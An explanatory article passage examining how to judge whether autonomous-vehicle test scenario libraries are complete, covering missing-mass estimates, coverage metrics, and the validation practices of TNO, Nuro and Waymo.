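A library can contain every type of situation and still lack important variants, such as cut-ins with very small gaps. In *How Much Data is Enough*, Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017) asked how much driving must be recorded before more data hardly change the picture of how someone drives. Their data came from a field study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and covered 67,754 stretches in which one of 46 drivers was following another car. For each driver, they looked at speed, acceleration, distance to the car in front and speed relative to it.

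They estimated the distribution of each quantity from a set of measurements, added 2,000 more (200 seconds of driving), estimated it again, and calculated the difference between the two estimates. They considered the data sufficient when that difference hardly changed from one step to the next. The median driver needed about 225 minutes. In a check on 21 drivers that treated all four quantities jointly, the median was 195 minutes and the range was 130 to 335.

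About four hours is surprisingly little, but Wang and colleagues had excluded slow traffic, cut-ins and lane changes, which left the most regular part of driving. Each step also added 200 seconds of data, a smaller share of the total each time, so part of the levelling off is simple arithmetic. And a driver may follow other cars for weeks before having to brake very hard, so if a distribution hasn't changed for an hour, perhaps nothing unusual happened in that hour.

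De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, pointed out that Wang's method looks at individual measurements instead of whole scenarios. They worked with complete manoeuvres and estimated how far the distribution still is from the true one, instead of how much it is still changing. Their measure of this error is

MISE(n) = E ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx

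where f is the true probability density, f̂ is the estimate from n manoeuvres, and E is the average over many imagined collections of that size. Since nobody knows f, they approximate the error from f̂ itself. The approximation has one term for the detail that smoothing removes and another for chance variation, which shrinks as manoeuvres are added. On artificial data, where they did know f, it followed the true error but came out somewhat too high.

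They then applied it to about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people, each described by its average deceleration, its drop in speed and its final speed. To bring the error down to 0.003, they needed about 800 manoeuvres if they assumed that deceleration is independent of the other two quantities. That assumption was fairly reasonable here because the correlations were low, but without it they would have needed roughly 28,000 manoeuvres, ten times as many as they had.

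For rare, extreme cases, de Gelder and colleagues recommend an error of about 0.001. Extending their fitted curves to that error gives 54,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and 13 million without it. At the rate of their recordings, recording 13 million would take about 270,000 hours. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but it suggests that estimating the ends of a distribution takes far more data than estimating the middle.

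TNO needs to know the extreme values to work out which cut-ins a manufacturer should reasonably foresee. It looks for a range of values outside which cut-ins occur less often than a threshold rate, say once in 10,000 hours. The drone recordings of German motorways imply about seven cut-ins an hour at 110 km/h, so only one cut-in in 70,000 may fall outside the range. But the recordings contain only 2,992 cut-ins.

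For such cases, TNO's 2024 report suggests extreme value theory, in which analysts fit a separate curve to the largest observed values and extend it beyond them. This should work if the most extreme cut-ins have much the same causes as the moderately extreme ones. It may fail when a driver falls asleep and drifts across the lane marking.

### Types chosen by a neural network

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) combined the coupon collector calculation with a neural network that forms the scenario types itself. They cut the highD drone recordings of German motorways into three-second excerpts, each showing one vehicle and up to eight others around it. They trained the network on 9,841 excerpts and checked it on another 4,217.

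The network must reduce each excerpt to one entry in a catalogue and then reconstruct the traffic from that entry alone. Excerpts that share an entry form a type. The researchers fixed the catalogue's size in advance at 64, 128 or 256 entries, and the largest version used 253 of its 256. Larger catalogues gave more faithful reconstructions.

They then counted how often each type occurred and calculated how many scenes they would need to be 95% confident of seeing every type, plus an imaginary one. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones and the formula for the imaginary type alone.

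| Known scenario types | Imaginary type: 1 in 1,000 scenes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (formula) | 2,994 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 15 motorway types, invented | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 motorway types, invented | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6 city types, from recordings | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 city types, invented | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
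| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 types | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 types | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 types | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

If an imaginary type makes up only one scene in 100,000, all the known types turn up before it does, so they hardly affect the last column. At one scene in 1,000, some known types can be rarer than the imaginary one, and the rarest of them then determines the total. This explains why Hauer and colleagues found that the number of types hardly mattered in their motorway examples, while Roßberg and colleagues found that it did.

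With 64 types, the requirement is 3,853 scenes, well below the 9,841 excerpts, so the motorway data count as complete. With 128 types, the requirement rises to 29,986, and the same data count as incomplete. One would expect an increase of about this size if just one of the 128 types had appeared exactly once in the training excerpts.

None of this shows whether further recordings would bring new types. The network has to assign every excerpt to some entry, even if the excerpt shows a car driving the wrong way. The researchers had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common, which they are not on a real motorway. The figures are also rough, because the researchers ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions that the planned precision would have required.

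A more direct test would be to plot the number of different types found against the number of scenes recorded. In Hauer's invented motorway example, 1,000 scenes contain 15 types and 50,000 contain 45, so between those two points, on average, about one scene in 1,600 was of a new type. The slope at the end of the curve, rather than this average, gives the chance that the next scene will be of a new type, which is the missing mass.

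### Counting what turned up only once

There is a way to estimate the missing mass from the library as it stands. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If n scenes contain N₁ types that turned up exactly once, then

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

With 40 such types in 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If we remove one scene from the library, its type will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that scene was its sole example. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 scenes, so the next scene recorded on the road should be of a new type about as often. With eight-second scenes at 110 km/h, this would mean a new type roughly every 60 km.

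A type with share p contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of N₁/n, and for rare types these are almost identical. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a guess about how many hidden types exist or how rare they are, whereas the coupon collector calculation does. It doesn't measure how dangerous the missing types are, so turning it into a risk takes further assumptions.

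In 2019, de Gelder and colleagues had already compared the search for missing scenario types to the unseen species problem in statistics, but they left it for later work. The studies by Hauer and Roßberg do not calculate the Good-Turing estimate either, although it needs only the counts per type that both already use. TNO's 2024 report still leaves it to future research to measure how far its types cover the traffic a vehicle will meet. None of these works therefore estimates the missing mass for a real driving library.

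### Bunches, new traffic and broad categories

Both the coupon collector calculation and the Good-Turing estimate assume that every scene is an independent draw from the same traffic, but recorded scenes come in clusters. A test car that passes the same roadworks every morning records the same unusual lane layout each time, and the car overtaking in the tunnel produces five scenarios at once.

A library looks more complete than it is when scenes of the same type bunch together in one drive. Suppose that, besides the 40 types seen once, the 10,000 scenes include 30 types that each appear three times, all in a single drive. The simple estimate counts only types seen once, so it leaves these out. If analysts instead remove one whole drive at a time and compare it with the rest, the 90 scenes of these types also count as new. The estimate rises from 40 to 130 in 10,000, or 1.3%, which is a better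 guide to what the next drive will bring.

Treating drives as the unit does not help with places where nobody has driven. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal the scenario types found in mountains. Likewise, a missing mass of 0.4% for Dutch motorways in summer does not apply to other roads or seasons.

TNO suggests combining recordings from different sources and fitting some cars with devices that save data only after a trigger, such as hard braking. This finds rare scenarios faster, but the data are no longer a random sample of traffic. De Gelder and colleagues note that simply merging sources with different distributions gives inaccurate estimates. TNO also promotes StreetWise as a way for developers to avoid "boring miles" when choosing data, but those miles are essential for estimating what is missing because they make up most of n.

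Traffic also changes. A vehicle that comes onto the market next year is absent from every existing recording, and Good-Turing estimation cannot account for it. Driverless cars may change how people around them drive. TNO therefore wants to keep collecting data after a driverless vehicle's release and to repeat the whole assessment with it.

Retraining affects this evidence less than it affects test results. Counts of how often people cut in on motorways remain valid for the next software version, although the tests drawn from them may not. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others and gets too close to one of them. A later version keeps a larger distance and passes the same test by not changing lane at all, so the test no longer provides information about its lane changes.

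Changing the categories is the easiest way to change the result. Merging the 40 types seen only once into a single type called "unusual behaviour" reduces N₁ and the estimated missing mass to zero, without any new recordings. Conversely, describing every scene down to the number plate makes each one unique, so N₁ equals n and the library appears to lack everything.

TNO has no fixed rule for how finely to divide situations into types, but it gives some reasons for splitting a type. Cut-ins from the left and from the right may need separate types if their statistics clearly differ. So may cases that call for different responses, since a car that cuts in while driving much faster may require no braking. By that second criterion, the right types depend partly on the software under test, and retraining could make a distinction important that didn't matter before. An estimate of missing mass therefore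 means little without the definitions of the types, which should preferably be fixed before anyone counts.

### A tail too long to fix

Even with an accurate estimate, engineers may be able to do little. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long warned that rare hazards may be too numerous to remove one at a time, which he calls the heavy-tail problem. If there were ten hazards and a car met each once per 100,000 km, it would meet some hazard every 10,000 km on average. The average would be the same if there were 100,000 hazards and the car met each once per billion km.

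If there are ten hazards, the engineers will have met each one about ten times after a million kilometres in traffic, and the chance that they have seen all ten is 99.95%. They can then correct the software for each hazard, which removes the danger if the corrections work. If there are 100,000 hazards, the same distance brings about a hundred encounters, nearly all with different hazards. Correcting the software for those removes 0.1% of the danger, so the car now meets a hazard every 10,010 km instead of every 10,000 km. Finding half of the hazards would take about 690 million km, which is more than two years of driving for Waymo's entire fleet at its present pace, and fixing them would take 50,000 separate corrections.

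Good-Turing estimation can distinguish these two kinds of traffic. After the first million kilometres, practically none of the ten common hazards has turned up exactly once, so the estimated rate of new hazards is close to zero. In the other traffic, about a hundred hazards have turned up exactly once, so the estimate is one new hazard every 10,000 km, which is correct. The engineers would know how often to expect a new hazard, but not what it will be.

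TNO considers real traffic heavy-tailed too. According to de Gelder and colleagues, it is not uncommon to meet a scenario for the first time even after millions of kilometres. Sharing scenarios would help considerably in the imaginary traffic. One company that drives 100 million km finds about 10% of the 100,000 hazards, while ten such companies together find 63%. A car would still meet one of the remaining 37,000 or so about once every 27,000 km.

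This arithmetic assumes that each hazard needs its own correction. But many rare hazards may share a cause, and software that learns to slow down for any object it can't identify could handle thousands of them without having encountered each one. Retraining on a hundred hazards might therefore remove far more than 0.1% of the danger, or it might make the car worse at situations it used to handle. Counts of scenario types can't be used to predict which will happen, because they only describe the traffic.

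## Nuro: measuring a library against a declared operating domain

Engineers can decide which scenarios to add next by comparing the library with the company's declared operating domain and looking for parts with few or no scenarios. An estimate of missing mass doesn't identify these gaps. Nuro, a Californian developer of driverless cars, makes this comparison. According to Bloomberg's *US Self-Driving Startup Nuro Begins Testing on Tokyo Streets* (2026), it has partnered with Uber and the carmaker Lucid and aims to compete with Waymo.

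### From an operating domain to a checklist

An operating domain such as "city streets by day and night, without snow" is too broad to check as a whole, so engineers break it down into road types, light, weather, road users and manoeuvres. Nuro calls the result a "hierarchical scenario space" in a job advertisement, *Senior Staff Systems Engineer Scenario Coverage Validation*. For example, engineers might divide junctions into those with and without traffic lights, and then divide those with lights into straight crossings and left turns. They sort the library's scenarios into the smallest divisions, which serve as a checklist.

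Most gaps appear only when conditions are combined. Applied Intuition's *Closing the Gaps*, which promotes the company's own testing software, gives the example of city junctions on rainy nights. Engineers compare tagged recordings and simulation results with the full definition of the operating domain, and a dashboard shows which combinations have few examples or none.

A checklist can also help engineers decide whether to put a car on the road. The business news site Verdict describes a Nuro patent on such a method. Engineers derive scenario categories from the operating domain, calculate failure rates from test scenes in those categories, and use figures per distance driven to check whether the software meets a minimum standard. Suppose a car turns left across oncoming traffic once every 10 km and the software fails one such test in 20,000. The software would then fail at one of these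 turns every 200,000 km. As in TNO's risk calculation, a missing category makes the software look better than it is. The patent alone doesn't show that Nuro makes its decisions this way.

### Sorting 90,000 scenes

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Nuro and Stanford University sorted 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of autonomous cars. They took their checklist from a large American study of human drivers, which divided conflicts (situations with a raised risk of a crash) into 95 types in six groups. In one type, for example, a car comes too close behind another, and in another it turns across the other car's path. The researchers used 68 types from four of the groups, although the counts for these groups in their own table add up to 75. They left out reversing and conflicts involving a single driver, such as a car losing grip and sliding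 off an icy bend.

A program found the scenes by searching the recordings for signs of a conflict, such as hard braking or a short distance to a collision, and cutting out the seconds around them. A largely automated tool designed by experts then marked 10,000 scenes with a yes or no for each of the 68 types. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and had it label the other 80,000 using a few still images from each. Finally, they trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception software already calculates from its sensor readings.

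A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, the vision-language model takes 69 seconds, and SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds. At those rates, labeling 90,000 scenes takes at least 15,000 hours for people and about 180 hours for SCOUT.

On 2,000 test scenes, about 18% of the conflicts SCOUT reported were wrong, and it missed about 21% of those present, averaged over the groups. The researchers compared SCOUT's output with labels from the largely automated tool, and they treat those labels as if people had made them.

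False labels matter most for rare types of conflict. If a type never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but SCOUT wrongly labels one scene in 10,000 as an example of it, the type will appear to be covered by nine examples, all of them false.

The labels also seem to be applied liberally. Yildiz and colleagues report that for 45 of the 68 types, the split between scenes with and without the conflict is more uneven than 70 to 30. The other 23 types must each occur in at least 30% of scenes, so the average scene, which lasts about ten seconds, would contain roughly seven types of conflict.

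Like the ranking by criticality in PEGASUS, the search for hard braking and short distances can miss automation risks, such as a car driving smoothly past something it failed to recognise. SCOUT has a related weakness because it relies on the output of the car's own perception software. If that software fails to detect a cyclist, SCOUT may have no record of the cyclist. When Nuro retrains the perception software, its output changes, so engineers would probably have to retrain and recheck SCOUT before comparing new coverage figures with old ones.

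With these labels, engineers can see which conflicts are rare in the library. Yildiz and colleagues do not say how many examples of each type would be enough.

### Filling a gap with a sentence

Once engineers know that a box is empty, they can wait for the situation to occur on the road, stage it on a track or simulate it. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), Nuro's account of how it validates its operating domain, shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a text description to fill such a gap. An engineer might write "a motorcyclist runs a red light from the left, at night, in rain". Nuro says on its website that its simulation combines road data with synthetic additions to improve realism and coverage.

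The generated scene may not match the description. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used a language model to turn written descriptions of hazards into programs for CARLA, a driving simulator. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% were free of programming errors, 91.5% matched the description, and 89.3% contained everything required. Nuro's generator may do better or worse, but at the same mismatch rate, about one in twelve scenes would end up in the wrong box unless someone checked them.

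Even a correct synthetic scene tests the software on only one invented version of the situation. It gives no information about exposure, and engineers must exclude it when they estimate missing mass, because the number of synthetic scenes depends on what they requested, not on traffic. Whether the scene is realistic enough is a separate problem. The method also works only for gaps that someone can describe.

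### Full bins, untested combinations

Chandra Shekar and Arab also calculated how well their scenarios covered the possible situations, and the result was a perfect score. They describe a pedestrian or cyclist crossing in front of the car by five quantities, each divided into steps, or bins:

- the car's speed, from 20 to 50 km/h (7 bins)
- the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second (5 bins)
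- the angle of approach, from 30 to 100 degrees (8 bins)
- the initial distance, from 10 to 50 metres (9 bins)
- the time of appearance, from 0 to 5 seconds (6 bins)

For each quantity, they divide the number of bins tested by the number of bins. Their Scenario Coverage Index (SCI) is the weighted average of these fractions. With equal weights, it is

SCI = (7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0

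which they interpret as 100% coverage of the parameter space. Nine scenarios are enough to get this score. For speed, angle and distance, they could look like this:

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Angle (degrees) | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance (metres) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
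| Time to cover the distance (seconds) | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

These nine fill every bin for the three quantities but include only 9 of the 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 combinations, less than 2%. High speeds always come with long distances, so the car never has less than 1.8 seconds. At 50 km/h and 10 metres, also within the ranges, it would have 0.7 seconds.

The study ran 1,024 scenarios, of which 512 involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The five quantities have 15,120 possible combinations, so these 512 runs covered at most 3.4% of them. The share may be much lower, because Chandra Shekar and Arab also write that they simulated each scenario 100 times, and the 512 runs may include those repeats.

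They also calculated the share of critical combinations tested, which was 87%. So a set of tests with a perfect index still missed 13% of the combinations they considered critical. They describe critical combinations only by example, such as a high speed with a short time to collision.

The index also depends on where the ranges end. The bins stop at a pedestrian speed of 9 km/h, a gentle jog, although one scenario has a child running into the road. A high index also doesn't mean that the car drives well. The driving program used in the tests comes with CARLA, and it crashed in 127 of the 1,024 runs. Some of the results look doubtful too, since one scenario is listed as a collision although its closest distance is 30 metres.

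### Pairs and triples

A stricter measure counts combinations of bins. For pairs, testers list every bin of one quantity with every bin of another, such as 50 km/h with 10 metres, and count how many of these pairs occur in at least one scenario. Triples work the same way with three quantities. A scenario described by five quantities contains ten pairs and ten triples, which gives the following numbers for the study's bins:

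| What the tests must include | Number | Scenarios needed, at least | Covered by nine scenarios, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single bin | 35 | 9 | 100% |
| Every pair | 485 | 72 | 19% |
| Every triple | 3,325 | 504 | 2.7% |
| Every combination of all five | 15,120 | 15,120 | 0.06% |

Covering every pair would take relatively few scenarios and would have forced the testers to include 50 km/h at 10 metres. But some crashes happen only when more than two or three conditions occur together. The fatal Tesla crash described at the beginning involved four, so a library could contain every pair and triple of those conditions and still lack a scenario with all four. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), coverage arguments usually deal with one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most.

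Another drawback of bins is that a car may stop in time at one end of a bin and crash at the other. *Towards scalable coverage-based testing of autonomous vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the ranges into safe, unsafe and unknown regions of any shape. A statistical model uses the results of completed tests to estimate the results of tests not yet run, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Regions where the uncertainty is large count as unknown and need more tests. Testers have to map the regions again after the car is retrained.

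### Counting tags

Much of an operating domain consists of categories, such as lorries or roundabouts, which have no natural range to divide into bins. De Gelder and colleagues therefore count tags. For a tag L and a scenario type C, N(L, C) is the number of scenarios of that type with that tag. If testers want n examples of every such pair, then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of types)

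where the sum runs over all pairs. Because of the minimum, a thousand examples of one pair cannot make up for a missing example of another.

They tried this on the highD drone recordings with 18 tags and 10 scenario types, which make 180 pairs. Every pair had at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. With n = 100, coverage by their counts averages 96.6%, because nine pairs have fewer than 100 examples. One of the nine has only 12, in which the test car changes lanes with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while a nearby vehicle changes lanes to the right. The average doesn't show how few examples the library has of this combination.

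The 18 tags describe only the types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres of vehicles, and leave out weather and light. If testers add the tag "snow" and the library contains no snow, the ten new pairs are all empty and coverage(10) falls from 100% to 94.7%. Removing the tag brings it back to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the description of the operating domain, which at least makes it harder to drop an inconvenient tag. Even then, the library may not reach 100%, because some pairs hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in on a road with a single lane.

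They also found that about 75% of all moments in the recordings belonged to at least one of their ten scenario types. Adding one more type, "no vehicle ahead", would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. Two very broad types, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover 100% of any collection of recordings.

Another measure is the share of nearby road users that play a main part in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles in the test car's lane up to 10 metres ahead. But vehicles two lanes away never played a main part, although one could change lanes twice and end up in front of the test car.

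None of these measures shows how well the declared operating domain matches the conditions a car will actually meet.

### Scenes as graphs

Tags are less suited to recording the relative positions of several vehicles. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each scene as a graph, in which every road user is a point and a line between two points means that one follows the other, drives beside it or comes towards it. In the recorded cut-in, the slower car first drives beside the test car, and then the test car follows it.

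They defined 18 patterns of two to five road users, such as a car following another with a third in the next lane, and used a program to search for these patterns within larger scenes. They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, a public collection from six American cities, with 2,050 scenes they simulated in CARLA. Across both collections, the patterns covered 62% of the road users.

One of the patterns is a cut-out at a junction, where the car ahead leaves the lane. It occurred in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones, or about six scenes. It would still count as covered on a checklist that only records whether each pattern occurs. The comparison also revealed gaps within patterns. In the pattern with a car ahead and another in the next lane, the car in the next lane often drove at 43 to 54 km/h in the recordings but rarely did in simulation.

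These patterns are again a list written by hand. To avoid needing such a list, Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to turn each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. Engineers could then look for recorded scenes with no similar simulated scene, including kinds of scene that nobody has named. So far, there are examples and plots of this but no coverage figure. The graphs also contain no information about weather or light, and the method cannot reveal a situation that is missing from both the recordings and the simulations.

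### How practitioners decide to stop

Companies have many measures to choose from, but they still have to decide when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries for about an hour each.

The practitioners plan their tests around the function (parking needs different scenarios from motorway driving), the requirements, the operating domain, the available data and the stage of development. One starts from what the company wants to demonstrate and works back to the evidence it needs. Two said they move tests to simulation where they can, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They still need real hardware to find problems such as communication delays.

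They decide when to stop testing in several ways. One compares the results with requirements set before the tests began. Two use performance and coverage figures to judge whether they need more tests, and two rely partly on experience when the figures are inconclusive. Two said that time and resources also affect how much they test. One described releasing in stages, each with a mileage target.

None of the nine reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient, though they had many ideas for adding scenarios, from road data or with the help of AI. One uses a formal safety argument but said that it still leaves open what "safe enough" means.

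In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker to look for answers in the research literature. Four of the practitioners proposed 12 questions, half of them about completeness, and a group of five rated the questions from 1 to 5. The two top-rated questions, each averaging 4.4, were about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. The first was how this design changes testing, and the second was how to argue that the testing is complete.

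For the first question, the researchers selected 16 papers, all on ways of generating critical scenarios. For the second, they found 159 papers and judged only one relevant. That paper proposes taking recorded scenarios for each driving skill, such as changing lanes, learning how their quantities vary together, and using this to generate further variations. The practitioners liked the approach, which resembles what they already do, but four questions remained open: what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, and how it relates to completeness and safety. The search was limited to end-to-end systems, which excludes the coupon collector studies, for example, so it does not show that research on completeness in general is this scarce.

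Both studies are small. Seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and none worked in the United States, where Waymo and Nuro have their headquarters. One person may not know everything a large company does, or may not be free to talk about it. Even a random sample of nine companies would have a 5% chance of including none with a method if 28% of all companies had one. Only five people voted in the carmaker's ratings, so changing one vote by a single point moves the average by 0.2. That is the gap between the top two questions and the next one, on whether simulations can be trusted.

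## Waymo: a library of conflicts and the decision to release new software

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient. For one large part of its testing, Waymo asks a narrower question: whether its software avoids a crash at least as well as an attentive person would when another road user does something dangerous. Waymo has been collecting these situations, called conflicts, in a library since 2016, and it runs new software releases through them in simulation. The result is one of twelve criteria that the company weighs before a release goes on the road.

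### Where the conflicts come from

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers assembled the library. In every scenario the Waymo car is the responder, which means it has to react to something unexpected that someone else does. Other tests cover dangerous situations that the car itself causes and failures such as a broken sensor.

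Experts begin with a checklist, much as Nuro does. They list the types of road user, where each starts and ends, the signs and traffic lights, the road features and the manoeuvres, and then combine them. They remove combinations that fall outside the operating domain or cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions both turning right. They then add circumstances that could make the remaining conflicts harder, such as a parked van that blocks the view, a steep slope or a low sun.

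They then compare the list with crash records. National databases show which types of crash happen, but they miss some kinds of collision and contain little about the seconds before impact. Waymo therefore also uses dashcam recordings, studies that filmed ordinary drivers for long periods, and the logs of its own cars. These recordings supply realistic speeds and accelerations for the scenarios.

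Waymo's road tests are the third source. When a test driver takes over from the software, nobody can see whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports the contacts predicted this way together with the real ones. If a conflict from the road tests is missing from the library, engineers write a set of scenarios to represent it.

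The library grew in this way when Waymo expanded from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers kept the scenarios that occur everywhere, such as a driver running a red light, and dropped those for roundabouts, which the new operating domain did not include. The new recordings contained too few real conflicts to count, so the engineers counted conditions that might lead to conflicts. Their cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and scooter or skateboard riders passing close and fast were 17 times as frequent in the two new areas. They added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. This method finds new dangers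 only if someone has guessed which conditions lead to them.

### Staging a conflict and making it worse

Most scenarios start on a closed test track. The crew first rehearses with only one road user moving at a time, and marks a line that the others must not cross. Then they stage the manoeuvre with real vehicles and people, or with mannequins where that would be too dangerous, while the car's sensors record. Engineers can change the recorded speeds and positions in simulation. Two drivers might stage the cut-in described at the beginning with a comfortable gap of 25 metres, and the engineers might then reduce it to 12. The engineers generate the sensor data entirely by computer for conflicts at high speed or with trams, which no test track has.

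Kusano and colleagues consider real or realistic sensor data essential because the software may be slow to recognise what the sensors detect. A simulation that gives the software the other car's exact position would hide such delays.

All the tests that count towards a release then run in simulation. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software before it begins driverless service in a new area. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track, and in most runs the simulated car has to be level with the real one or ahead of it. Because the car must be free to hit its target, this check works only with soft dummies, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. It therefore provides little evidence about how well the simulator handles conflicts between vehicles, which make up 52% of the library.

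### Choosing and grouping the tests

The library held more than 13,000 concrete scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo wants conflicts whose outcome depends on how well the driver reacts, so the scenarios were not a random sample of traffic.

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of another while travelling 30 km/h more slowly, then holds its speed. If the closing speed is v, the gap is d, and the driver behind takes t seconds to react, the braking needed to avoid contact is v² / (2(d − vt)). On dry asphalt, a car can brake at up to about 8 or 9 metres per second squared.

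| Gap | Braking needed after 0.8 seconds | Braking needed after 1.4 seconds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 1.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | Both drivers avoid the crash |
| 15 metres | 4.2 m/s² | 10.4 m/s² | Only the faster driver avoids it |
| 8 metres | 26 m/s² | Contact before braking starts | Both crash |

Only the middle case distinguishes a good driver from one who responds slowly. Waymo's engineers therefore run their model of a human driver with several response times and check statistically whether its failure rate in each group of scenarios changes with response time. If it does not, they add scenarios to that group.

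Kusano and colleagues argue that adding more easy scenarios would not affect the comparison, since the software and the model would both pass. This argument fails for automation risks, which are situations that people handle easily but the software may not. If Waymo's software mistook a plastic bag for a pedestrian, the scene would still look too easy to include. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge these failures and leave them to other methods, such as hazard analysis and simulated drives through old logs.

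Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other party involved, and also compares overall results for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. In each group, the software must have no more collisions and no more probable serious injuries than the model. The grouping prevents good results with cars from making up for bad ones with pedestrians, but results within a group can still cancel out. In a group of 400 scenarios, for example, the model might crash in 80 and the software in 70, with the software avoiding 40 of the model's crashes but adding 30 in scenarios where the model doesn't crash.

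The scenarios are also not weighted by how often they occur on the road, so unlike TNO's risk calculation, the test gives a comparison that cannot be turned into a crash rate. If the car avoids one collision by braking hard or swerving, the test does not estimate the chance that a third vehicle then hits it.

### Is the library large enough?

Waymo says its library provides "comprehensive coverage of hazardous situations" and can serve as a starting point for any city, because the most common types of crash are similar everywhere. Kusano and colleagues make a more careful argument. Each of their scenarios represents a segment of similar conflicts, rather than one of every possible combination of values, which they estimate could make the library hundreds or thousands of times larger. They expect the collection to converge on a representative set for an operating domain as crash records, expert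 analysis and road tests fill the remaining gaps. They also prefer a fixed set to a program that keeps searching for new failures, because two releases are hard to compare if they were tested on different scenarios.

In one check for gaps in the library, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 conflicts from road testing in which the test driver took over and the simulated car then collided. The library lacked 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. The researchers take this as a sign that the library already covered most conflicts.

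It is also close to a direct measurement of the library's missing mass. Among new conflicts that ended in a simulated collision, about one in four was of an unlisted type, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The share among all conflicts would be lower if the software does worse in unfamiliar conflicts, which may well be the case. But a safety test most needs to include the conflicts that end in collisions.

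Waymo then added scenarios for the 106, so the gap was smaller by the time service began. To show that the library converges, Waymo would have to repeat the review periodically with new events and find that the share not covered keeps falling.

### An attentive driver as the pass mark

Waymo calls its original model of a human driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". This driver is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Waymo considers this a high standard because every real driver sometimes looks away.

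The model's response time comes from recordings of real drivers who were watching the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first sign of something unusual until the danger is clear. It is short if a car swerves abruptly and long if it drifts slowly over the lane marking. A smaller value of *a* makes the model react faster in every conflict. Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, which makes the test stricter. At 50 km/h, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner would give the model 2.8 metres more to brake.

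The simulator then tries three responses for the model: braking alone, swerving left and swerving right. It keeps the best outcome. This makes the pass mark harder to reach, because a person would have to choose before knowing how the conflict ends.

A program also estimates the chance of serious injury in each collision. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if that chance is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for children on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

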